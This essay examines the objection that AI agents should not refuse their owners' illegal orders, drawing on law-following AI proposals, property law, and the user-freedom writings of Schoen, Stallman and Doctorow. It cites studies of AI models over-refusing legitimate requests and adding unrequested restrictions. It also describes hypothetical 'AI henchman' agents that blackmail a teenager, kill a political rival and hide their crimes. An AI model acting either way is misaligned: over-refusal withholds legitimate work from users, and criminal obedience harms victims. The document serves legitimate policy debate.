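# Should a product police its owner? The tool-neutrality objection to AI agents that refuse illegal orders

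## What the principle claims and which proposal it opposes

The tool-neutrality principle is the view that a product should carry out its owner's commands, whether or not they are lawful, and that the legal system should deal with an owner who breaks the law. Most people take this for granted about simple tools. A crowbar works as well for a burglar as for someone locked out of his own shed, and after a burglary the police look for the burglar, while nobody expects the manufacturer to explain why the crowbar worked.

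The principle is harder to take for granted with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning and taking actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running software. An agent can read an order, work out that obeying it would be illegal, and refuse. Some lawyers and AI researchers want developers to build agents that do refuse. The tool-neutrality objection is that a product should not police its owner.

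### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

The fullest statement of the proposal is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article by four legal scholars. It concerns agents more capable than any on sale at the time, which could do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. The article calls an agent loyal if it consistently acts for the benefit of its principal, the person or body it acts for, and follows the principal's instructions. The developer has to decide what a loyal agent does when its principal orders a crime or would profit from one. A law-following AI refuses to break the law. An "AI henchman", the article's name for the alternative, is a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its principal.

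A good AI henchman avoids offences that would land its principal in court for little gain, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But it has no aversion to lawbreaking as such, and O'Keefe and colleagues give reasons to think it would make a better accomplice than a human. It would be less likely to betray its principal for a plea bargain, and its memory might be erasable. It might also hide its crimes from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

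They illustrate the danger with two invented cases. In one, a gang plants an agent in a cryptocurrency chat group to find people who have just made money. The agent finds a sixteen-year-old whose coins are suddenly worth over $100,000, fabricates compromising pictures of him, and threatens to send them to everyone he knows unless he hands over 90 per cent. In the other, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, an order that a human soldier would have had a legal duty to disobey. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

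Having the agent understand its principal's wishes better would not help in either case. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems reliably follow constraints that people set. Most work in it aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI does what its principal intends, whether or not that is lawful or good. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. O'Keefe and colleagues still want intent alignment, because an agent that ignores its principal's wishes is uncontrollable and may break laws that the principal wanted it to keep. But they argue that it is not enough, because a criminal with a perfectly intent-aligned agent has a henchman. So they keep intent alignment and add obedience to law as a side constraint.

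They choose law over ethics mainly because they see it as more legitimate. Elected legislatures make the law and courts settle what it means, whereas AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group. They think it reasonable to worry about such a group's values overriding users' lawful requests, and they cite Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 produced racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and refused to draw a white couple. Someone who resents moral instruction from a software company can therefore agree with part of their argument. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), a group of seventeen that includes O'Keefe, have since taken up the broader subject in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*.

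Present law puts duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so strictly speaking it cannot break the law. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) compares telling AIs to follow the law today with telling cows or rocks to follow it. The paper proposes a new category, the "legal actor", which would bear duties without necessarily having any rights. A defender of tool neutrality can fairly point out that the new category is needed because the law now treats the agent as a thing.

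### How much the proposal asks for

The principle claims less than its name suggests, since O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They care most about the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and much less about niche rules. Murder, for example, matters more to them than jaywalking. They are open to agents that run some legal risk, partly because it is often hard to predict how a law applies to new facts, and partly because legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

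They also think the case is strongest where agents exercise government power. Immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits after the fact, so a safeguard that works beforehand is worth more there. They say they are unsure about other settings. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter piece for general readers, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) concede more. They have no "strong opinions" on how to regulate agents under private control, and they expect that police and civil suits can provide a significant guardrail against private henchmen. That is close to what a believer in tool neutrality would say about private owners. The principle barely applies in government anyway, since the official who gives the order does not own the agent. The main disagreement is therefore over private people and firms, where the proposal is put forward with the least certainty.

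The proposal, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) state it in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, requires an agent to refuse illegal orders and not to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to find new customers, and the agent breaks into a competitor's mailing list. The shopkeeper never asked for that and may be held responsible for it. A rule that stops the agent from doing this doesn't reduce his authority over it. If anything, the tool view supports such a rule, because a tool that breaks the law without being told to is defective.

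Some owners would welcome the burglary. O'Keefe and colleagues quote psychologists who found that people seldom tell a delegate outright to break ethical rules; they name the result they want and ignore how the delegate gets it. A limit on illegal means would frustrate such an owner, but he can hardly complain that his tool disobeyed a command he took care not to give. The objection is therefore much stronger against the refusal of explicit illegal orders than against the limit on means.

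This also shows how a neutral tool differs from a henchman. A henchman looks for profitable crimes unprompted, while a neutral tool commits only the crimes its owner orders. The difference may not hold when owners give an agent a broad goal and let it choose the steps. That depends on what kind of thing an agent is.

### Three claims inside the principle

"A product should obey its owner" runs together three claims, and a person can hold any of them without the others:

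- No refusal: the product does not decline its owner's orders.
- No reporting: the product does not watch its owner or inform on him.
- No outside control: nobody except the owner has the final say over what the product does.

Law-following AI contradicts "no refusal". It is compatible with "no reporting", at least as O'Keefe and colleagues define law-following AI, because an agent that declines to forge a document and tells nobody meets their definition. They even suggest that refusal could reduce snooping, because a government confident that private agents obey the law would have less cause to investigate the people who use them.

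"No outside control" is more complicated. A company that sets its own agents to refuse illegal orders from staff has given up no control to anyone. The conflict arises when the owner cannot switch the refusals off, which advocates of an owner override (a design that always lets the owner overrule other people's restrictions) have long opposed. Here the article goes further than its modest tone suggests. Among the options that O'Keefe and colleagues list for lawmakers is an offence of knowingly possessing an agent that is not law-following. Another is computer chips that would not support an agent unless a private or public body had certified it, which they compare to Apple's control over which apps an iPhone will install. They do not commit themselves to either option for private users. Still, a reader who would accept an agent that sometimes refuses might object to a chip that supports only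 certified agents.

### The objection in standard form

Put as briefly as possible, the argument runs:

1. An AI agent is its principal's tool.
2. Owners have a right to tools that obey them.
3. So an AI agent should not refuse its principal's orders.

The argument is valid only with the added assumption that the principal owns the agent, because its first premise is about principals and its second is about owners. That assumption is often false. Someone who rents a hosted agent, which runs on the provider's computers, gives it orders without owning it, and so does an employee who uses the firm's agent. The assumption fits best when the agent runs locally, with the model files on the user's own machine.

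"A right to tools that obey" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody may forbid an owner to have an obedient tool or take it away from him, or that manufacturers owe him one. On the first, weaker reading, an owner has grounds to resist a ban on possessing obedient agents, but not to complain about a company that chooses to sell only agents that refuse. To conclude that an agent should not refuse, the objector needs the stronger reading or a separate reason why makers ought to supply obedient agents.

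The principle also relies on the law to deal with the owner afterwards. O'Keefe argued against a version of that idea years before the article appeared, in *Law-Following AI 4: Don't Rely on Vicarious Liability* (Cullen 2022), a forum post published under his first name. Vicarious liability is liability that falls on one party for another's wrongs. The article adds that lawbreaking by a sophisticated agent may be hard to detect, that causation may be hard to prove, and that corporate defendants can arrange their affairs so that there is little to collect. These difficulties are serious, but they vary from case to case, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's own remark about police and civil suits is a reason not to treat them as decisive for private owners.

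Nobody seems to have published the objection to law-following AI in this form. The version above is reconstructed from older debates about property, control over one's own computer, repair, and the duties of carriers and sellers. The closest statement in the discussion of the proposal comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote as writing in 2023 that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". Andreessen does not mention illegal orders in that line, and O'Keefe and colleagues quote it only to show that critics of alignment work tend to assume AI will be easy to control. They also acknowledge a related worry, that a badly designed requirement for private developers to prove their agents safe before release could seriously infringe personal liberty.

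Critics have mostly raised objections other than tool neutrality. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the legal-actor category and the technical feasibility of aligning an AI to law. Readers who replied to O'Keefe's 2022 posts said that statutes written for today's technology would work badly when applied to tomorrow's, that many laws are badly drafted or deliberately too broad, and that a powerful optimizer would find ways to corrupt the legal process around it. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the 2025 workshop worried that treating AI systems as legal actors could draw attention away from their developers. Participants also discussed how people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. That last complaint is the closest to tool neutrality, because both concern living with a machine that lets no violation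 pass. But a less rigid agent would resolve that complaint without satisfying someone who thinks the agent should never refuse.

### Four sample orders

It is easy to accept or reject an argument this general based on whichever example comes to mind, so this report uses four test cases throughout. Each is an order from a private principal to an AI agent. The legal notes are rough and refer to US law.

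| Order | Who may suffer | Whose property the agent touches | How clear the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a tractor's emissions control to finish a harvest | The public, slightly, through dirtier air | The farmer's own tractor | A general ban on tampering, with room for repairs |
| Remove the copy lock from an e-book the user bought | The publisher and author, if copies spread; otherwise perhaps nobody | The user's own copy, though often under a licence | Restrictive but contested, with exemptions |
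| Cut a tenant's electricity to force him out | The tenant, directly and at once | The landlord's building, which is the tenant's home | Fairly clear: most states forbid it |
| Send forged invoices | Whoever pays them | Other people's money | Very clear: it is fraud |

The four orders differ in more than how bad they are. The landlord may own every wire that his agent switches off, so the tenant's case shows that owning a thing is different from having the right to do as one likes with it. The farmer and the reader are acting on things they bought, and in the reader's case it may be hard to name anyone who is worse off. The only important thing of his own that the forger uses is the agent.

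The orders also show that the dispute might be narrow. An agent that obeyed only the laws O'Keefe and colleagues care about most, the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law, would refuse to send the forged invoices and would probably refuse to cut off the tenant. It might well unlock the e-book and disable the emissions control.

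## What owning a thing entitles a person to

Someone who has paid for an agent may feel that every refusal takes back part of what he bought. Set out in steps, the property argument for tool neutrality is:

1. The principal owns the agent.
2. Ownership includes a right to use the thing owned.
3. An agent that refuses an order deprives its owner of a use.
4. So a built-in refusal takes away part of what the owner has a right to.

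### How far an owner's dominion reaches

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone called property the "sole and despotic dominion" that one man exercises over the things of the world, to the exclusion of everyone else. That definition suits people who want full control of their machines, and the writer Cory Doctorow draws on property rights in his campaign against locked computers. Open Casebook's *Ownership*, a collection of readings for law students, reprints it alongside a more limited definition, also by Blackstone, in which property is the free use, enjoyment and disposal of what a person has acquired, without any control "save only by the laws of the land". Under the second definition, owning a crowbar never included a right to use it unlawfully.

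The despotism in the famous phrase is an owner's power over other people's access. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company wanted to deliver a mobile home across a retired couple's snow-covered field. The couple refused several times, but the company's employees ploughed a path anyway. A jury awarded the couple one dollar for the trespass and $100,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge struck out the punitive damages, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin restored them, reasoning that the real harm was the loss of the couple's right to keep others out.

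By the same reasoning, the owner of a computer has a serious complaint if its maker accesses it after the sale to watch him or to change how it works, though American courts protect movable goods less strictly than land and usually require proof of some damage. This complaint supports "no reporting" and "no outside control". It gives little support to "no refusal", because an agent that declines to forge an invoice has not given anyone else access to the computer.

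Other writers include the limits on use in the definition of ownership. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham writes that a person has general property in a thing when he may use it in every way except those that the law forbids for special reasons. These reasons are harm to another individual, to the community or to the owner himself, and they apply even to a sword that he owns "in full property". The forged invoices and the tenant's electricity fall under harm to an individual, and the tractor's exhaust under harm to the community.

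The standard modern account is "Ownership" (1961) by Tony Honoré, later Regius Professor of Civil Law at Oxford (short biography in Hodgson, 2012, *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)*). It lists eleven "incidents", the usual ingredients of full ownership in a developed legal system. They include the rights to possess a thing, use it, decide who else may use it, take income from it and sell or destroy it. They also include a liability to lose the thing to one's creditors and a prohibition on harmful use. For example, the owner of a car may not drive it at his neighbour or through the neighbour's gate. On Honoré's account, this limit is part of owning a car, so a legislature that enforces it does not reduce the owner's rights.

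A defender of tool neutrality can accept all this and correctly point out that the prohibition falls on the owner. The law forbids him to drive through the gate, but it does not require the car to refuse. Honoré's list therefore cannot establish that makers should build refusals into agents. It does establish that the owner loses nothing he was entitled to when an agent refuses an order that is in fact illegal. The property argument is stronger when the agent gets the law wrong, because a farmer whose agent refuses a lawful repair has lost a use that ownership covers.

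### A liberty to use and a claim to be served

Even for lawful uses, a "right to use" may entitle an owner to less than it seems. The American jurist Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different legal relations. In the strict sense, which he suggested calling a "claim", a right places a duty on someone else. If X has a claim that Y stay off his land, Y has a duty to stay off. A privilege, or liberty, is only the absence of a duty. X is at liberty to walk on his own land because he owes nobody a duty to keep off it, but that liberty alone places no duty on anyone else.

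Hohfeld gives the example of a shrimp salad whose owners tell X that he may eat it if he can, but do not promise to keep out of his way. X wrongs nobody if he manages to eat the salad, and the owners do not wrong him if they hold the dish so tightly that he cannot get at it. Hohfeld also quotes an English judge who thought the supposed "perfect right to fire off a gun" meant only that a man is free to fire one so long as he infringes nobody's rights.

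An owner's freedom to use his property does not oblige a gunsmith to make a gun without a safety catch. Many household goods prevent lawful uses. A blender that will not run with its lid off frustrates a cook who wants to add oil slowly. He may tape down the switch, but property law gives him no claim that the manufacturer should have left it out. If owners have no such claim for lawful uses, it is hard to see how they could have one for unlawful uses.

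Owners do hold some claims. The owner of a salad has a claim that other people not take it, and the owner of an agent has a claim that they not meddle with it. This affects the third premise of the property argument. If a company sells an obedient agent and later issues an update that makes it refuse orders, the company has arguably taken a use away from the buyer, unless he agreed to such updates. If the agent refused orders from the day he bought it, he never had that use. He may still have a grievance if the company advertised an agent that would obey every order, but it would be about a broken promise.

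On the stronger reading of "a right to tools that obey", an owner has a claim, in Hohfeld's sense, which means that makers have a duty to supply obedient agents. But Hohfeld thought that one person's liberty does not imply duties for other people. He wrote that whether the law ought to add such a duty was "ultimately a question of justice and policy".

### What a seller can hold back

American courts have had to decide how much control a manufacturer keeps over a product it has sold, and one leading case involved a product designed to block a use its maker had prohibited. Justia's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc* (2017) summarises the two sets of terms on which the printer company Lexmark sold its toner cartridges. Customers could pay full price and do as they liked with the cartridge, or buy it at a discount through the "Return Program" if they signed a contract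 to use it only once and to pass it on to nobody except Lexmark. WIPO's *US Supreme Court rewrites the rules on patent exhaustion* explains that the discounted cartridges also carried a microchip to prevent reuse.

Firms known as remanufacturers acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. HotHardware's *US Supreme Court Protects Consumers' Right To Refill Ink Cartridges* quotes the Supreme Court as saying that many of these firms "developed methods to counteract the effect of the microchips". Lexmark sued the remanufacturers for patent infringement.

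A patent lets its holder stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. Under the doctrine of exhaustion, the holder loses those powers over a particular item once it sells the item. Lexmark, which sold patented printer cartridges, argued that it had kept some of them by stating restrictions at the time of sale. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), Chief Justice Roberts rejected this argument for the Court, holding that a sale exhausts all the seller's patent rights in the item "regardless of any restrictions the patentee purports to impose". All eight justices who took part agreed about cartridges sold in the United States. Justice Ginsburg dissented only on those sold abroad.

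The Court was concerned about people who deal with a product after its maker sells it. Techdirt's *Strike Three* reproduces the Court's example of a shop that restores and sells used cars. The business works because the shop knows it can repair and resell any car brought in by its owner. If every parts maker kept patent rights in its parts after selling them, the shop would have to investigate the rights in each part.

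Contract law still gives a seller some control. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc*, a law firm's note on the decision, notes that a patent holder may negotiate restrictions on use or resale with a buyer, if it enforces them through contract law. Lexmark could in principle sue a customer who broke a signed Return Program contract. Suing a remanufacturer who had signed nothing would be much harder. Hohfeld covered this situation too. If X promises Y never to eat a salad that X owns, X loses the liberty to eat it as against Y but keeps that liberty as against everyone else.

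The microchip matters more to tool neutrality than the contract does. The Court held that the remanufacturers did not infringe Lexmark's patents by reusing cartridges that Lexmark had designed to prevent reuse. It did not hold that Lexmark had to leave the chip out, and nobody had asked the Court to do so. So an owner can have the right to bypass a built-in restriction even if the maker had the right to include it. If a company sold AI agents outright, as Lexmark sold cartridges, it could not use its patents against a buyer who removed the refusals, but the buyer could not require the company to remove them.

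### Licensed, not sold

Under copyright's first-sale rule, the owner of a lawful copy of a book may lend it, resell it or give it away without asking the publisher. Software companies avoid the rule by declaring that they license their copies rather than sell them. A federal appeals court accepted this in *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a case about second-hand copies of a design program. It treated a customer as a licensee where the company says that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfer of the software and imposes notable restrictions on its use. Oddly, this test lets a company add restrictions to escape a rule that protects buyers from them.

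A licensee has much less than an owner. Under a definition that Hohfeld takes from another judge, a licence is merely permission to do something that would otherwise be a trespass, and using it for years gives the licensee no interest in the land. In *The End of Ownership* (2016), the American law professors Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz argue that licence terms of this kind have removed rights that consumers believe they are buying. In 2009, for example, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* that customers had bought for their Kindles. Such terms now cover machinery as well. The tractor maker John Deere has claimed that farmers hold only a licence to the software in tractors they own.

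All this undermines the premise that the principal owns the agent. But an objector can reply that his lack of ownership is part of his grievance. If companies have used small print to take ownership away from people, telling those people that they own nothing is a poor answer. That reply is partly fair, and it is a good reason to reform licensing. Reform would not get him an obedient agent, though. Lexmark's customers owned their cartridges outright, and Lexmark was still free to sell them cartridges with the chip inside.

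### Who owns a hosted agent, and who owns a local one

A customer of a hosted agent has an account and a contract, and the provider runs the same model for many other people. Unlike someone who hires a car, he does not even have temporary possession of a particular thing. He usually owns the documents and devices that the agent works on, but owning a house does not entitle anyone to the services of a particular locksmith. When a hosted agent refuses an order, the property argument fails at its first premise, because the customer does not own the agent. He may still have a complaint under his contract if the provider promised something else.

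The argument is stronger for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces) so that others can download and run it. The user owns the machine that holds his copy of the model, but what he may do with the copy depends on the licence. The widely used MIT and Apache licences allow almost anything, whereas Meta released its Llama models under terms that forbid illegal uses. Lawyers have not settled whether copyright covers model weights, since a training process produces them, not a human author. If it does not, such terms bind a user only as far as he has agreed to them by contract.

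Whatever the licence says, a user who has an open model's files can alter them, and people often retrain such models to remove their refusals. Because he owns his machine, he can object if anyone gets into it to put the refusals back. He can also object to the most drastic measure on O'Keefe and colleagues' list, a chip that would run only certified agents, because it would limit what his own computer can do. But ownership doesn't entitle him to have developers train a model without refusals in the first place. Like the remanufacturers, he has the product and, as far as property law goes, is free to modify it himself.

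### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to directly protect computer ownership from state interference. Montana was the first state to pass such a law, which the governor signed on April 16, 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a "fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools" from the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. It requires government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computational resources "for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The act counts hardware, software and machine learning as computational resources, so it covers a locally run agent.

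The phrase "for lawful purposes" appears in the Act's preamble, findings and operative section, and in the codified version, Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025). The Act therefore gives nobody a right to use an agent for fraud, and its list of compelling government interests includes dealing with conduct that "deceives or defrauds the public". It restrains only state and local government, so it does not apply to a company that sells only law-following agents. It also leaves intellectual property law unchanged, so software licences keep whatever force they had.

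The Act requires anyone who runs critical infrastructure with a "critical" AI system to write a risk-management policy. Its definition of "critical" excludes chatbots and similar tools if they are subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits unlawful content. The legislators evidently saw no conflict between a right to compute and a maker's ban on unlawful output. A use policy is weaker than a refusal, though, because a user can ignore it.

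The Act would matter if Montana adopted another of O'Keefe and colleagues' options and made it a crime to knowingly possess an agent that is not law-following. A person who wanted such an agent for honest work could argue that the ban restricted what he may own, and the state would have to show that no milder measure would do. This solidly supports the weaker reading of "a right to tools that obey", that nobody may forbid an owner to have one. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a rule that only required sellers to build refusals in. Such a rule would obstruct no lawful purpose if the agents never made mistakes, but real agents would sometimes refuse lawful orders, and the outcome might depend on how often. The protection is limited in any case, because the Act does not override federal law and a later Montana legislature could repeal it.

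Other states have considered similar laws. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), an article from a free-market think tank in Michigan, reports bills in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina, the last apparently modelled on Montana's. A group of New Hampshire legislators also sought to amend the state constitution. The article is unreliable on Montana's law, because it describes a shutdown requirement that the enacted text does not contain, but it is good evidence of what the campaigners want. It describes their principle as "lawful access to computing" and quotes a supporter of the Ohio bill who said that fraud, deception and harassment would stay illegal.

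### The four orders

The farmer is free to disable the emissions control as part of a repair that the law allows, and an agent that wrongly refuses to do it may deprive him of a lawful use of his tractor in the middle of the harvest. Property law lets him do the job himself or find another agent, but it does not require the maker of his current agent to help. If he only wants to keep working and the law forbids the tampering, owning the tractor does not entitle him to do it.

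The reader with the locked e-book has the best case of the four. He paid for something that the shop probably invited him to "buy", and perhaps nobody will be worse off if he unlocks it. But the shop probably licensed the book rather than sold it, and American copyright law restricts breaking copy locks, even for people who own their copies. If an exemption covers him, he is free to break the lock, and if he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, he can first remove whatever makes it refuse. He still cannot demand that the provider of a hosted agent break the lock for him.

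In the landlord's case, property rights count against the man giving the order. When he granted the lease, he gave the tenant possession of the home and much of the right to exclude others that Blackstone admired. Owning the wiring does not give him those rights back. The tenant can exclude strangers and, within limits, the landlord himself.

The forger can appeal only to his ownership of the agent. Even if that ownership is complete, because he trained the model himself on a computer he built, he has no liberty to use the agent to take other people's money, which is their property.

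## User autonomy and the demand that computers obey their owners

Property law lets the owner of a computer change how it works, but it does not require anyone to sell him an obedient one. Campaigners for users' freedom think makers should sell obedient computers anyway, because they believe a person should decide what his own computer does. Their writings are the closest thing to a published defence of tool neutrality, but they are about copy locks and web browsers, not software that can understand an order and object to it.

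### Trusted computing and owner override

In the early 2000s a group of companies that included Microsoft, Intel and AMD planned to add security hardware to personal computers, under the name "trusted computing". Seth Schoen worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, and liked most of the plan. Schoen, in *Trusted Computing* (2003), welcomed a form of storage that would keep a private diary unreadable to a virus, for example. He objected to one feature, remote attestation, which lets a computer prove to somebody else what software it is running. It works roughly like this:

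1. As the computer starts, it calculates a hash of each important program. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. A chip on the motherboard records the hashes.
3. A remote party, such as a bank's website, asks what the computer is running.
4. If the owner agrees, the chip signs the recorded hashes with a secret key and produces a certificate.
5. The bank compares the hashes with those of software it accepts, and decides whether to deal with the computer.

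A hash identifies a program but does not show whether the program is good or bad. The owner could turn the chip off or decline to send a certificate, but she could not send a false one.

Schoen objected to that last restriction. The bank could use the certificate to detect a virus, but it could also detect that the owner had chosen a different browser and turn her away. The design treated her as "just another attacker or adversary". At the time, some online banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers who preferred another set it to identify itself as Microsoft's, which attestation would have prevented. Schoen expected companies with market power to use attestation to shut out rivals' software, force upgrades and enforce copy restrictions.

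Schoen's remedy, Owner Override, changes the fourth step so that an owner who is physically present can make the chip sign hashes of her choice instead of the real ones. He proposed it in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, a short article for *Linux Journal* the same year. A virus is not physically present, so attestation would still expose changes made without the owner's knowledge. A company would own its office computers, so its staff could not use the override against it. Schoen admitted that game companies could no longer use attestation to stop cheating, and that researchers who farm out calculations to strangers' computers could not use it to check that the strangers were running the right program. The hardware companies had so far resisted the idea.

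In *Owner Override*, the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold was not sure they were wrong. He pointed out that companies could lock out rivals by other means, and that every service worried about malicious users would lose a protection. He suggested keeping the certificates truthful and regulating the companies that receive them, so that they could turn a computer away for security reasons but not to hurt a competitor. He conceded that companies might pass off commercial motives as security, and he did not choose between the two approaches. Like tool neutrality, his alternative leaves the machine alone and has the law deal with whoever misuses it.

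Owner Override would let an owner make the chip certify something false to a third party who is relying on the certificate, which goes further than stopping the machine from disobeying her. Few people will mind if the falsehood is about a browser. But a bank might one day want proof that an AI agent asking to move money is a kind that refuses to commit fraud, and an override would let a fraudster's agent pass as one. The case for the override therefore depends on what the other party has a legitimate interest in knowing, which an owner's authority over her own computer does not settle.

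### Stallman on the freedom to run programs

Richard Stallman founded the free software movement, which holds that users should control their programs. The first of its four "essential freedoms", freedom 0, is to run a program as you wish, for any purpose. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), Stallman defends this freedom against developers who want to write ethical conditions into their software licences.

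He argues that a licence condition against fraud would be superfluous where fraud is already a crime, a law he calls "right and proper", and using free software does not shield a fraudster from prosecution. A condition against torture would fail because licences depend on the state for enforcement, and a state that tortures will ignore them. People also disagree about ethics, so if every developer added his own conditions, an operating system built from hundreds of components might forbid meat processing in one part and military use in another, and nobody could count on it for anything. Finally, he thinks such conditions are wrong in principle. He accepts that people will use pens to write terrible things, including orders to torture a dissident, but he tells pen makers that "you must not have the power to control people's activities through their pens".

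Some of this does not carry over to law-following AI. The proposal relies on public law, so agents would not follow a different set of scruples for each developer, although laws vary between countries. Stallman's remark about torture also supports built-in refusals, because an agent that refuses on its own does not need a court to stop it. O'Keefe and colleagues give a similar reason for thinking their proposal is strongest in government.

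He also concedes that developers may decide what functions to write, and need not write features that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. An agent's refusal to forge invoices looks like a missing feature if the developer never taught it to imitate other firms' letterheads, but more like a restriction on use if the agent could do the job and its developer trained it to decline.

Stallman probably cares more about whether users can undo the restriction than about how it is classified. The GNU Project's *Opposing Digital Rights Mismanagement* describes his anger at the TiVo, a television recorder that ran free software. Buyers could get the source code and change it, but the machine would not run once they installed the changed version. The equivalent for an agent would be a refusal that the computer's owner cannot remove. His position therefore supports "no outside control" more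 clearly than "no refusal". A follower of Stallman has much less reason to object to an open-weight model that refuses some orders if its user may retrain it.

### Doctorow's rule

Cory Doctorow (2011) made the demand general in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' conference in Berlin. He compared computers to wheels. Bank robbers use wheels to get away, but nobody asks for a wheel that is useless to robbers, because nobody knows how to make one that would still be useful to everyone else. Legislators can ban hands-free phones from cars because a car without one is still a car, and Doctorow thinks they wrongly treat computers the same way. No one knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. The nearest thing is an ordinary computer with a hidden program that watches what the owner does and stops him. Sony,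 for instance, shipped six million music CDs with software that hid itself from the computer's owner and interrupted attempts to read the sound files.

In 2017 he reduced his view to two laws. Boing Boing's *Technology should serve us, not boss us around* gives the first as "Computers should obey their owners" and the second as a rule that it should always be legal to tell the truth about computers and their security. He admitted he could write a hundred stories in which the laws went wrong, but he still thought them less harmful than building computers to control the people they are meant to serve, and he urged his readers to be hard-liners.

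An agent can refuse to forge an invoice without a hidden program, because the refusal is part of how the agent responds. The computer underneath it can still run anything, including a different agent. Doctorow's technical point therefore doesn't affect most of the law-following proposal. It does apply to measures that would stop people from replacing the agent, such as the chips on O'Keefe and colleagues' list that would support only certified agents. The comparison with wheels is also weaker, because an agent, unlike a wheel, can sometimes tell whether its user is a robber.

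Doctorow and the others rely on four arguments that are easy to confuse. One is about who knows most, another about security, a third about who should be responsible for a decision, and the last about bad laws.

### What the owner knows and the designer does not

Doctorow (2012), in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, argues that programmers cannot foresee every situation in which people will use their code. He borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that the knowledge needed for good decisions is usually found close to the decision. "We're smarter at the edge than we are in the middle," Doctorow says, and his example is the personal computer. In the early 1980s, office workers smuggled in their own machines to run spreadsheets, over the objections of computer departments that were sure they knew best, and the firms made a great deal of money as a result.

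Doctorow's argument that computers should obey their owners was about software whose rules a programmer fixes in advance. An AI agent considers each order when it arrives, and the owner can explain the reason for it. A farmer can tell the agent that a sensor has failed, that he is testing the exhaust system and that he will restore the controls tonight. But a farmer who is lying can tell it the same story, and the agent usually cannot check. It would refuse almost nothing if it believed every such explanation, but rejecting them all would make it as rigid as the software Doctorow complained about.

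Local knowledge also has limits as a reason for obedience. It can justify obeying an owner when a fact about the situation makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful, but not when the owner says he knows the act is illegal and wants it done anyway. Other people may also know things the owner doesn't. For example, a tenant may know that her insulin is in the refrigerator when her landlord orders the electricity shut off.

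The argument does predict a cost that researchers can measure, which is how often models refuse people who are doing nothing wrong.

### Measurements of mistaken refusals

The most realistic requests come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. What the students ask of an AI model is therefore legitimate. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 of these requests to three models and found that the models refused 12.2 per cent, counting any answer that declined, deflected or kept to generalities as a refusal. The rate was 43.8 per cent for system hardening, which means closing off a computer's weak points, and 34.3 per cent for analysing malicious software. The models refused no requests to analyse logs, which seldom contain words that sound like an attacker's.

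One result supports Doctorow directly. Students sometimes explained that they were on the defending team or that the contest was authorised, which ought to have made the models more willing to help. Instead, the models refused 21.8 per cent of these requests, against 11.6 per cent of the others. That might only mean that students explained themselves when the task looked suspicious. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to remove the explanation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such explanations with people trying to trick them. All three models date from 2024 and have since been superseded several times.

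Newer models still make such mistakes when they act as agents. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models that used tools in simulated workplaces, in conversations averaging about fifteen turns. Some of the simulated users had honest aims and others tried to lead the agent astray. An over-refusal meant that the agent refused something the workplace's policies allowed, or added restrictions that seriously got in the way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) had an over-refusal rate of 7, Claude Opus 4.6 had 17, and the worst of the thirteen had 33. Asif and colleagues call these results preliminary. They also built the scenarios to be hard to judge, so the rates are probably higher than a user would meet in ordinary office work.

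Developers report far lower figures. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of harmless test requests from its developer, Anthropic, up from 0.05 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the documents Anthropic published with the model. Both sets of figures can be right, because refusal rates depend on which requests are tested. A model that almost never refuses a harmless question may still refuse many requests from someone whose lawful job resembles a crime. The balance between refusing malicious requests and accepting legitimate ones also varies between models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that on cyber-related coding tests Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

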